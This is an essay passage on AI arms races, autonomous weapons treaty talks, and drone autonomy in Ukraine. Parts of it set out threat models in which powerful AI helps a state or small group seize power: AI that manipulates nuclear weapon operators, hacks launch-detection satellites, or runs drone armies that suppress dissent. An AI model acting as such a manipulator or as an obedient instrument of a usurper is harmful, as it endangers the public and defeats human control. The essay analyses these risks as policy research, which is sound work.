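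China's government has expressed a similar fear of falling behind. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, predicts that warfare will become "intelligent" and warns of a growing technological gap between China's forces and the world's leading militaries. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council also described AI as a new engine of economic growth and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

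Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. The war in Ukraine has since given Russia a more immediate reason to automate, because it has to match an opponent that uses drones in huge numbers. Ukraine's reason is practical, since it is defending itself against a larger army. In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems, and Russia later set up its own.

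### Arming democracies while fearing automated armies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to win this race but shares many of the fears of people who worry about a coup. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he considers what might happen if a data centre held the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He argues that if one country's military owned such a system and no other country had anything similar, it would outsmart the others at every turn. He also argues that millions or billions of armed drones under AI control could defeat any army, and could suppress dissent by following every citizen.

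Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter such a country. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also take over another through surveillance and propaganda, without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that these methods may not be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also accepts that drones can counter drones, but only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. The leading country might use each generation of AI to design the next and move further ahead.

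Amodei therefore wants democracies to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China, which he thinks is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. He also wants AI companies to supply the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies. But he would arm democracies "carefully and within limits", and he says they should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, because they could help to defend Ukraine or Taiwan. His main fear, which also underlies the coup scenarios, is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such weapons directly.

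Amodei has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. The Decoder mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and others who point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic later fought the Pentagon over the limits it wanted on military use. Amodei's commercial interest does not make his argument wrong, and he lists AI companies, including his own, among the possible threats.

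*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls it strange that Amodei uses Chinese repression to justify American weapons when he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Amodei could answer that he also fears conquest. His argument still has a weak point here, and he himself accepts that several equally strong powers could each use AI to repress their own populations. A balance of power does much less to protect people from their own governments than to protect governments from one another.

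### Objections to racing

A government in a hurry may buy weapons before it knows how they fail. Military Times reports that Hegseth intends to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. He argues that conditions in Ukraine change too fast for slow procurement, and a drone that has passed three years of trials may be obsolete. Testing this way makes sense for common faults, such as losing a target when the enemy jams the signal, because soldiers will notice them within days. But if thousands of drones run the same software and it occasionally mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, combat may reveal this rarer fault only after people have died.

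Racing can also provoke the rival it is meant to deter. China's generals cannot tell whether the Pentagon is buying drones to defend Taiwan or to attack China, so they buy more of their own, and American planners treat those purchases as proof that they were right to hurry. Reuters reports that security experts in both countries have called for guardrails and some consensus on military AI. People who favour racing answer that one country cannot end the race by slowing down alone. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the researcher Damon Binder discusses why competition makes it hard to sustain a decision to grow slowly. That is a good reason for a country not to slow down alone, but it is not a reason to reject an agreement that each side can check.

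The plan to outproduce everyone carries the greatest risk of provoking rivals. A government that expected to become permanently irrelevant would have a strong reason to attack or blockade the leader while it still could. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, so he shows only that the plan might work economically. Amodei's answer would be a coalition of democracies strong enough to defend its members and contain autocracies, but the coalition would have to survive until it became that strong.

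The last objection is that a state that automates its army to resist foreign enemies also builds the force a usurper at home would need. Davidson adds that a small group might seize the United States and then use obedient AI to stop the trade that spreads technology, which it would have to do for the country to outgrow the rest of the world. Amodei accepts the danger and proposes oversight and requiring more people to cooperate before an order can be carried out. Others can point out that the Pentagon still plans to keep soldiers alongside its machines. These replies are reasonable while a country has time to act on them. But every additional person who must approve an order slows it down, and a government that believes it is losing the race will be tempted to stop requiring their approval.

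## The view that AI will spread widely and change the physical world slowly

Many researchers doubt that whoever builds the best AI first will soon be far stronger than everyone else, which is the assumption behind the fear of losing an AI race. They think a new technology brings little power until firms, offices and armies learn to use it. They think this usually takes decades and that rivals acquire the technology in the meantime. If they are right, the owners of AI will need other people for a long time and will have plenty of competitors.

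The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed whole societies. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, so their argument does not depend on progress stalling. They leave out military AI because much of it is classified and competition between armed forces works differently. Applying their view to weapons therefore requires a separate theory, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers one.

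### Why use lags behind invention

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, application and adoption. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the language model. Application, which they call innovation, turns the method into a product. Adoption begins when people decide to use the product and spreads through an economy as organisations, laws and habits change. When a program that reads company accounts is released, a tax office might buy it within weeks. But the office would gain little until it had retrained its auditors, changed how it chose whom to audit, and found out whether courts would accept the program's findings.

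Safety concerns limit how fast AI spreads where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Errors like this are hard to find in complex models. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they might commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Regulators add to this caution, for example by supervising medical devices.

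Developers also learn slowly when failure is dangerous. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. Cruise, which deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that market forces often reward caution, though a handful of car companies is a small sample.

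Even a safe and useful technology may require people to reorganise their work. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Physical jobs also include many tasks besides the one a machine can take over. Truck drivers inspect and repair their vehicles, secure loads, guard valuable goods and deal with customers. The sociologist Karen Levy, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, expects machines to take over these tasks much later than motorway driving. Robots would have to become capable and plentiful before they could take over the rest of the work.

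Popular figures on AI use can exaggerate how far it has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to their critics, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. That barrier fell quickly when OpenAI released GPT-5, which selects a model automatically. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to choose them. An agent that installed itself and learned an office's procedures might remove larger barriers in the same way, although it could not change the law or make a ministry trust it.

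### Wide use and concentrated ownership

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a few companies or governments can keep powerful AI to themselves. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and better algorithms and hardware keep making it cheaper to match earlier models. A rich state can easily afford even a leading model. Open-weight models spread the technology further, though they lag behind the best closed ones.

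They also expect people to remain in charge of AI, and a growing share of jobs to consist of telling it what to do and checking the results. Factory work changed in a similar way when machines took over much of the manual labour and people began to monitor assembly lines and deal with breakdowns. An owner who depends on thousands of people to supervise AI can still face a strike.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI will suddenly make everyone else unnecessary, but it does not rule out concentrated ownership. Millions of firms could use AI agents while renting them all from three companies. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the harms that matter most if AI is a normal technology, and they warn that a fault in one widely used model could expose every product built on it. They want governments to encourage competition and open models, and they oppose most attempts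 to restrict powerful AI to a few licensed developers. In their 2025 reply they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so wide ownership is partly something they hope governments will bring about.

### Why adopting widely may matter more than inventing first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to competition between countries in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, and that the country that spreads them most widely benefits most. His account differs from a common explanation, that countries rise by dominating the newest industries.

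In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. Ding argues that Japan fell short because American firms put computers to wider use. In both cases, training many competent engineers mattered more than having the best laboratories.

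Ding's argument weakens the case for racing to build the most advanced AI. A country that used slightly worse models in every workshop and government office could outproduce one with better models used by only a few companies. The argument also gives governments a reason to spend on technical colleges, digital records and power grids as well as data centres.

However, Ding's theory comes from a few historical cases in which people had to learn to use machines that could not teach them. AI can teach people how to use it, and it might also make up for a shortage of engineers, as in Tom Davidson's example of American AI teaching German workers to build robots. That would help AI spread widely but also quickly, so the two halves of this view do not always support each other. If AI is easier to adopt, a few countries are less likely to keep it to themselves, but everyone has less time to adjust.

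### Which weapons spread

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the more a military innovation costs and the more an armed force must reorganise to use it, the fewer forces adopt it. The cost depends partly on whether civilian industry already makes the technology. Reorganising can mean new training, different careers for officers and a new idea of what the force is for.

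Britain pioneered aircraft carriers during the First World War, but few navies ever built their fleets around them. Carriers are costly and require deep reorganisation. Navies had to train pilots and deck crews, coordinate escort ships, and promote aviators over officers who had spent their careers on battleships. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it also spread unevenly. Horowitz found that younger groups adopted it more readily than older ones with settled ways of fighting, such as the Provisional IRA.

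Small drones are cheap, and civilian industry makes most of their parts. A platoon can use one to look over a hill or drop a grenade without changing how it is organised, so Horowitz's theory correctly predicts that they will spread fast. Using thousands of them is harder because an army then needs pilot schools, repair workshops, and programmers who can respond when the enemy changes its jamming. This need helps explain why Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems.

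An AI-directed force, in which software coordinates large numbers of machines, would be far more demanding. It would need sensors, secure communications, computing power and a steady supply of machines, and its officers would have to hand over decisions they now make. Under Horowitz's theory, it would take many years for more than a few states to have such a force. Even the Pentagon, the richest defence ministry, has not yet set up its Autonomous Warfare Command.

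The theory therefore supports both the hope that military power will spread and the fear that it will concentrate. The richest states will not necessarily reorganise first, because large, successful armed forces have the most careers and habits to protect. Ukraine, for example, rebuilt much of its army around drones while fighting for survival. AI could also make reorganisation easier than it was for the navies that adopted aircraft carriers, because a government that replaced headquarters staff with software would not have to retrain them, although it would still need senior officers to accept the change.

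### How drones help weaker forces

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine showed how much damage small drones can do to a stronger country. Its security service hid 117 of them in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and used them to attack several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Even on the lower estimate, cheap drones destroyed bombers that Russia will struggle to replace. But the attack took about a year and a half to prepare and required an intelligence service that could work unnoticed in enemy territory.

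Armed groups with far fewer resources can also use drones effectively. On 21 August 2025, a drone attack on a police helicopter in Antioquia, in north-western Colombia, killed at least twelve officers on an operation against coca crops. The government blamed dissidents from the FARC, a guerrilla army that made peace in 2016. Helicopters had long given the state an advantage in remote areas, and cheap drones made them more dangerous to use.

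In both cases, drones helped the weaker side inflict losses but not take control of a country. Citizens might likewise use drones to hamper a ruler with an automated army. Criminals and coup plotters could use them too, so widespread drones could weaken a government's ability to enforce its decisions without giving ordinary people more say in them.

A weapon can also spread much further than the ability to mass-produce it. A group with 200 drones can make a road unsafe for months, but an army that loses 10,000 a month needs factories, a reliable supply of motors and batteries, and engineers who keep changing the design. For 2025 alone, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching the drone's camera feed. Ukrainian manufacturers depended heavily on Chinese parts. Almost everyone could therefore get drones while only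 a few countries could make enough of them for a long war. This is the most serious weakness in the argument that cheap weapons will prevent power from concentrating.

### What AI's progress has overtaken

AI has improved faster than many sceptics expected, and some of their claims are out of date. The economist Luis Garicano said in April 2026, in Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that nobody could still doubt AI's importance after the models of the previous two months. Narayanan and Kapoor never doubted its importance, but they wrote in April 2025 that its effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest. In July 2026, Narayanan told AI researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly.

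In their 2025 reply, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human help. That is no longer a fair description either, because OpenAI's agents now complete many short research tasks alone, though this is still a long way from an AI designing its own successor.

Two of their predictions are harder to judge. They expected that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, when discussing an earlier experiment, that people often give to charity willingly, so an AI system that raised more money than human fundraisers would not disprove the prediction about persuasion. In a fair test, the AI would have to persuade people to give up something they clearly wanted to keep, and few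 ethics committees would approve such a test with high stakes.

Their claim that better AI does not quickly transform work has held up better. Prospect magazine reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, yet employs 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists. One hospital proves little about other jobs, but radiology was supposed to be easy to automate. Garicano said that even translation work had not declined, although Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded heavy job losses among translators. Garicano expects AI's impact to be on the scale of the industrial revolution's, but he thinks slow steps such as clinical trials will limit growth.

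AI research itself still depends on human judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies, which are also the subject of an August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor listed in their *At a glance*. The agents did all the engineering on research questions whose answers were still unpublished, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Two cases cannot show how long this weakness will last.

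Narayanan and Kapoor reply to their critics that faster progress in the laboratory does not count against their view, because better AI cannot remove most of the obstacles to its use. Laws, institutions and the need for real-world trials, they say, lie outside the AI system. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expected the largest effects to take decades. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that an effect can be unprecedented even if it arrives gradually at first. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in their 2025 reply, where they say they are only proposing that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. That advice is reasonable while obstacles to adoption remain, but it does not show that the obstacles will remain.

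Narayanan has since become more cautious about AI self-improvement. In 2025 he and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026 Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thought no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

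The best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is how fast organisations adopt AI for tasks where mistakes are serious. They wrote in 2025 that they had not seen rapid adoption of this kind and would worry if they did, because regulators might not be able to act in time. Armies at war are the most likely exception to slow adoption, because they can test a weapon on the enemy within days, answer to few outside regulators, and may accept a high failure rate if the alternative is losing.

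## The view that people must keep the decision to use lethal force

Even if AI agents become able to fight, governments could agree by treaty that people must keep control of decisions to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has asked for such a treaty for years. So has Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, and most governments support them. Supporters of a treaty object to leaving the decision to a machine for four reasons, and each reason supports a somewhat different rule.

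### Why a person should decide

One argument for this view is that letting a machine choose to kill people violates their dignity. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensor readings match a description of a target, and nobody considers whether the particular person it fires at should die. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, called this "a moral red line" and said that better technology could not fix it, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). The argument applies even to enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill.

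The argument might seem to condemn much of ordinary warfare, since an artillery crew also kills people it never sees. Supporters of the argument can answer that the crew at least chose a place and a time. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, when or where.

The laws of war also require judgement. Soldiers have to distinguish civilians from combatants, call off attacks that would do disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats, or a soldier trying to surrender. Judging proportionality is harder still, because a commander must weigh a military gain against likely civilian deaths, and the gain depends on how the rest of the battle is going. Unlike the argument from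 dignity, this reason for leaving the decision to people would weaken if machines learned to make such judgements well.

Responsibility is a separate problem. Suppose a drone destroys an ambulance. Its programmer didn't foresee the error, its commander followed the manual, and no court can punish the drone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots* that it may then be unfair to blame anyone. Hinds insists that the commander remains accountable, but a court would struggle to convict a commander of a war crime that he neither intended nor could have predicted. The state that used the drone could still owe compensation, even if no individual could be blamed. Armies could reduce the problem by using only weapons whose effects a commander can foresee.

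The last reason is that a force of machines needs very few people's consent, which also underlies the coup scenarios. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that human rights groups have warned that autonomous weapons could end up with repressive governments or terrorists. Making the machines more accurate and obedient might satisfy someone concerned about mistakes, but it would make this worry greater.

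### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies develop and use the others. Cordula Droege, one of its officials, says the aim is to set "red lines that should never be crossed", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

The prohibition covers weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. A drone that kept learning after launch and changed its criteria for choosing targets would probably be banned as unpredictable. A drone that attacked anyone carrying a rifle would be banned for targeting people, however accurate it was.

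In 2021 the ICRC proposed restrictions on other autonomous weapons. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, and only where there were no civilians. The rules would limit how long a weapon operated, over how large an area and on what scale. A person would have to supervise it and be able to switch it off. A ship could therefore keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

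The line between targeting people and targeting objects is hard to defend on grounds of dignity alone, since a drone that destroys a tank also kills its crew. It makes more sense as a rule about judgement. A tank is nearly always a military target, while a person might be a civilian, or a soldier who is legally protected because they are wounded or surrendering.

### What governments had agreed by September 2026

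Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text at a preparatory meeting a few days later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. He said the text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law, and includes measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

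The description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. In den Bosch also explained, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, how the description applies to groups of targets. If officers choose a particular enemy formation and a weapon attacks the vehicles in it, the officers have determined the targets, so a single human decision can cover many killings. If they instead tell the weapon to attack tanks in general and it decides which objects qualify, the weapon counts as autonomous.

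Governments disagree about what the text commits them to. Türkiye said that the words "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, and Panama complained that the text lacked practical guidance on how to exercise control.

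The ICRC's proposal goes beyond what many governments have in mind, as an earlier draft shows. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' draft as of December 2025, prohibited attacks on civilians and barred states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that no one could use lawfully. Both rules largely restate what the laws of war already imply. The ICRC would also forbid machines to attack enemy soldiers, even accurately, which is legal today.

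### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention's 128 members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. Russia delayed the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported. The United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

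The talks ended at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Governments agreed to produce an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Governments settled on a softer verb, reported as "develop" or "elaborate". The experts will recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this possibility was "still open", Anews reports. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

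A month earlier, a resolution calling for negotiations had won 163 votes in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). In December 2025, the full Assembly had adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). China did not vote against the October resolution, though it had told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

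That large majority was enough to pass the resolution in New York but not to decide the matter in Geneva, where the Convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles and says they objected chiefly to a binding result. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organization's Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. But the rule is meant to keep the major military powers in the negotiations, and South Korea argued in September that an agreement needs those states to work in practice.

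Supporters of a treaty have two ways around the consensus rule. One is Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference, and Panama has suggested looking into it. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), 66 members have said they are ready to negotiate from the experts' text, and 65 would be a majority. But some of them might not want to confront Washington and Moscow, and the conference might still decide by consensus.

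Governments could instead write a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as they did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined that treaty, and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same problem, because the countries most likely to need the weapons would have the strongest reasons to stay out or withdraw.

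### The case against a binding treaty

Both sides accept that the laws of war, including the ban on attacking civilians, already apply to autonomous weapons. The United States concludes from this that no new treaty is needed. In its paper for the conference, it argued that nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful, and that governments can update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. It also wanted to avoid having one set of laws for countries that ratify a treaty and another for everyone else. These arguments appear in a Bulgarian article that relays Newsweek's reporting, *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре* ("A machine should not decide whether a person dies").

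But the existing rules, which forbid disproportionate attacks, do not specify how much a commander must know about a weapon's likely targets before launching it, or how long it may search for them. Austria fears that each country will answer these questions differently. The disagreement over what "control" means suggests that they already do, and guidelines that each government interprets for itself would do little to change that.

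The strongest humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is that they might make fewer mistakes than people. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a family's car because he could be killed if he waits another three seconds. A robot could wait, since losing it would cost only money. The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed this idea in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, adding that machines do not take revenge for dead comrades. The US paper likewise says that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

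Human control does not guarantee restraint. KIOS cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and it reports that people were still in control of the drones used in such conflicts. A rule requiring a human decision would not have prevented those deaths. But Arkin's argument supports giving soldiers better machines more clearly than it supports removing the soldiers' decision. Software could warn an operator that a car holds children and block the shot, while a person still had to approve any attack. The army would gain much of the safety but lose some speed, which would matter more in some fights than in others. An operator has time to think about a parked lorry but not about fifty incoming missiles, and the ICRC's proposal would let a machine respond to the missiles.

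A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for a factory that makes nerve gas, but two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval. Inspectors would need to examine the software, but Türkiye has said that the experts' text must not require anyone to share source code or training data. An army could also change the software with an update after the inspectors left. A government could record its operators' decisions and show the records to investigators after a suspicious strike, but it could falsify them.

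A treaty can work even if compliance is hard to verify. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has no inspectors, yet armies have not made such lasers a normal weapon. But blinding soldiers offered little military advantage. Autonomous drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio link offer a great deal, so governments would be more tempted to cheat on a ban on them and quicker to suspect others of cheating.

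### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version calls vaguely for "appropriate" human judgement, but it does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. To support this call for judgement, it requires developers to test each weapon under realistic conditions. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask its operator for instructions.

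Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026, so these rules may have changed since. The Pentagon can rewrite them without a vote in Congress, which is one reason campaigners want a treaty.

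### What a treaty on war would leave out

The Convention applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. The experts' text also concerns the law of armed conflict, so a new protocol would not by itself stop a government from using autonomous drones against protesters or giving them to its police. Human rights law limits killing by the police everywhere, but a state that wanted a specific rule on autonomous police weapons would have to pass it at home or negotiate it in another forum. The treaty would therefore do least where force that needs no human consent is most dangerous, which is when a ruler uses it against his own citizens.

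Even in war, a requirement for human judgement would not keep many people involved. If one officer may choose an enemy formation and send a thousand drones against it, an army could obey the rule with a handful of officers. Someone planning a coup would need to win over only those few. To preserve soldiers' power to refuse, a law would have to require several people to agree to an attack, or limit how many weapons one person may command. A treaty on the use of weapons also would not affect who owns the factories that make them or the chips that run them.

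## Can AI agents fly drones and direct weapons?

An officer could send a thousand drones against an enemy formation only if the drones did most of the work themselves. That work consists of five functions:

- Stable flight: keeping the drone level and on course.
- Navigation without satellite signals: working out where the drone is when an enemy jams GPS.
- Terminal guidance: steering the last part of the flight to a target that a person has chosen.
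- Target selection: deciding what to attack.
- Direction of many vehicles: dividing routes and targets among a group, and adjusting when some are lost.

Software flies drones very well, and it steers them to a chosen target well enough that both armies in Ukraine use it in combat. Its results are more mixed when it navigates by camera. Both armies have only begun to let it select targets, and single operators have directed large groups of machines mainly in exercises.

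The software that guides a drone to its target recognises shapes in a camera image and steers the drone towards them. Language models are too slow for this, so researchers have tested them mainly as commanders and planners.

### Flying and finding the way

Autopilots have long handled ordinary flight. Sensors measure a drone's tilt and speed many times a second, and a program adjusts the motors to correct any error. Flying as fast as the best human pilots is harder. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, describes Swift, a drone that learned to race in a simulator and then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It used only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. But Swift had trained for one track, and the human pilots coped better with crashes and changes in the light.

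The US armed forces have tested AI in much larger aircraft. From December 2022 to September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put a modified F-16 under AI control for 21 test flights. Some were mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots sat in the AI-controlled jet but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which side won.

The Air Force is also developing uncrewed jets to accompany its fighters. Two designs, by General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. Anduril said that nobody flew its jet with a stick and throttle, although a person supervised. All these flights took place in airspace the testers controlled. They show that software can fly a fast aircraft, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope with an enemy trying to confuse it.

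Drones in Ukraine often can't use satellite navigation because both armies jam the signals. Ukrainian intelligence believes this is why Russia's V2U attack drone navigates by camera, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The drone compares the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s, as *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) points out in its study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, published by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian outlet AIN. The technique has since become much cheaper, so an army can afford to use it in a drone that flies only once.

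Snow, fog, darkness and bomb damage can make the ground look different from the stored pictures, so camera navigation is probably better at getting a drone to the right part of a city than to the right building.

### How jamming pushes both armies towards autonomy

In *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, Anton Shekhovtsov identifies jamming of the radio link between operator and drone as the main force behind drone development in this war. A pilot who steers by camera must receive video from the drone and send commands back. The link often fails just before the drone reaches its target, because the drone descends behind trees and buildings and gets closer to any jammer protecting the target. If software can finish the flight, losing the link in those last seconds matters much less.

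Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. But the cable limits the drone's range, which software does not, and each drone still needs its own pilot. Every improvement in one army's jamming therefore gives the other a reason to hand a little more of the flight to software, even if its commanders would prefer to keep a person in charge throughout.

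Terminal guidance came first. UNIAN's *Грозное оружие* (2024) reports how Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who later became a government adviser, described the Russian version in January 2024. The pilot flies the drone to the right area and draws a box around a target on a tablet, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. Beskrestnov said this doubled a drone's price but made it better at hitting fast-moving targets. He thought an ordinary infantryman could hit most targets after a short course.

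Terminal guidance therefore reduces an army's need for training more than its need for people. A novice can do what once took a skilled pilot, but someone still has to fly each drone to the area and choose its target.

It also seems to make drones more effective. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a Ukrainian strike from November 2025 in which a drone completed its attack after the enemy disrupted its link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that drones that could operate without a steady link hit their targets 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for ordinary ones. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial, and soldiers may save their best drones for the clearest targets, which would exaggerate the software's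 benefit.

Ukraine's drone makers can add terminal guidance to an ordinary drone by installing a ready-made module. In 2025 Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 such modules under a Pentagon contract. That order would have equipped less than 1% of the 4.5 million first-person-view drones that Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other companies also sell modules, so the true share was higher, but McAuliffe writes that AI-guided drones are still a small percentage of the total and that nobody has a reliable count.

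General figures about drone use don't measure autonomy, because human pilots flew most of the drones counted. Shekhovtsov writes that drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides. The claim that drones make over 95% of strikes counts attacks rather than people killed or wounded. Both figures could be right, since an army might send three drones after one soldier, while a single shell might wound four.

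### Drones that choose their own targets

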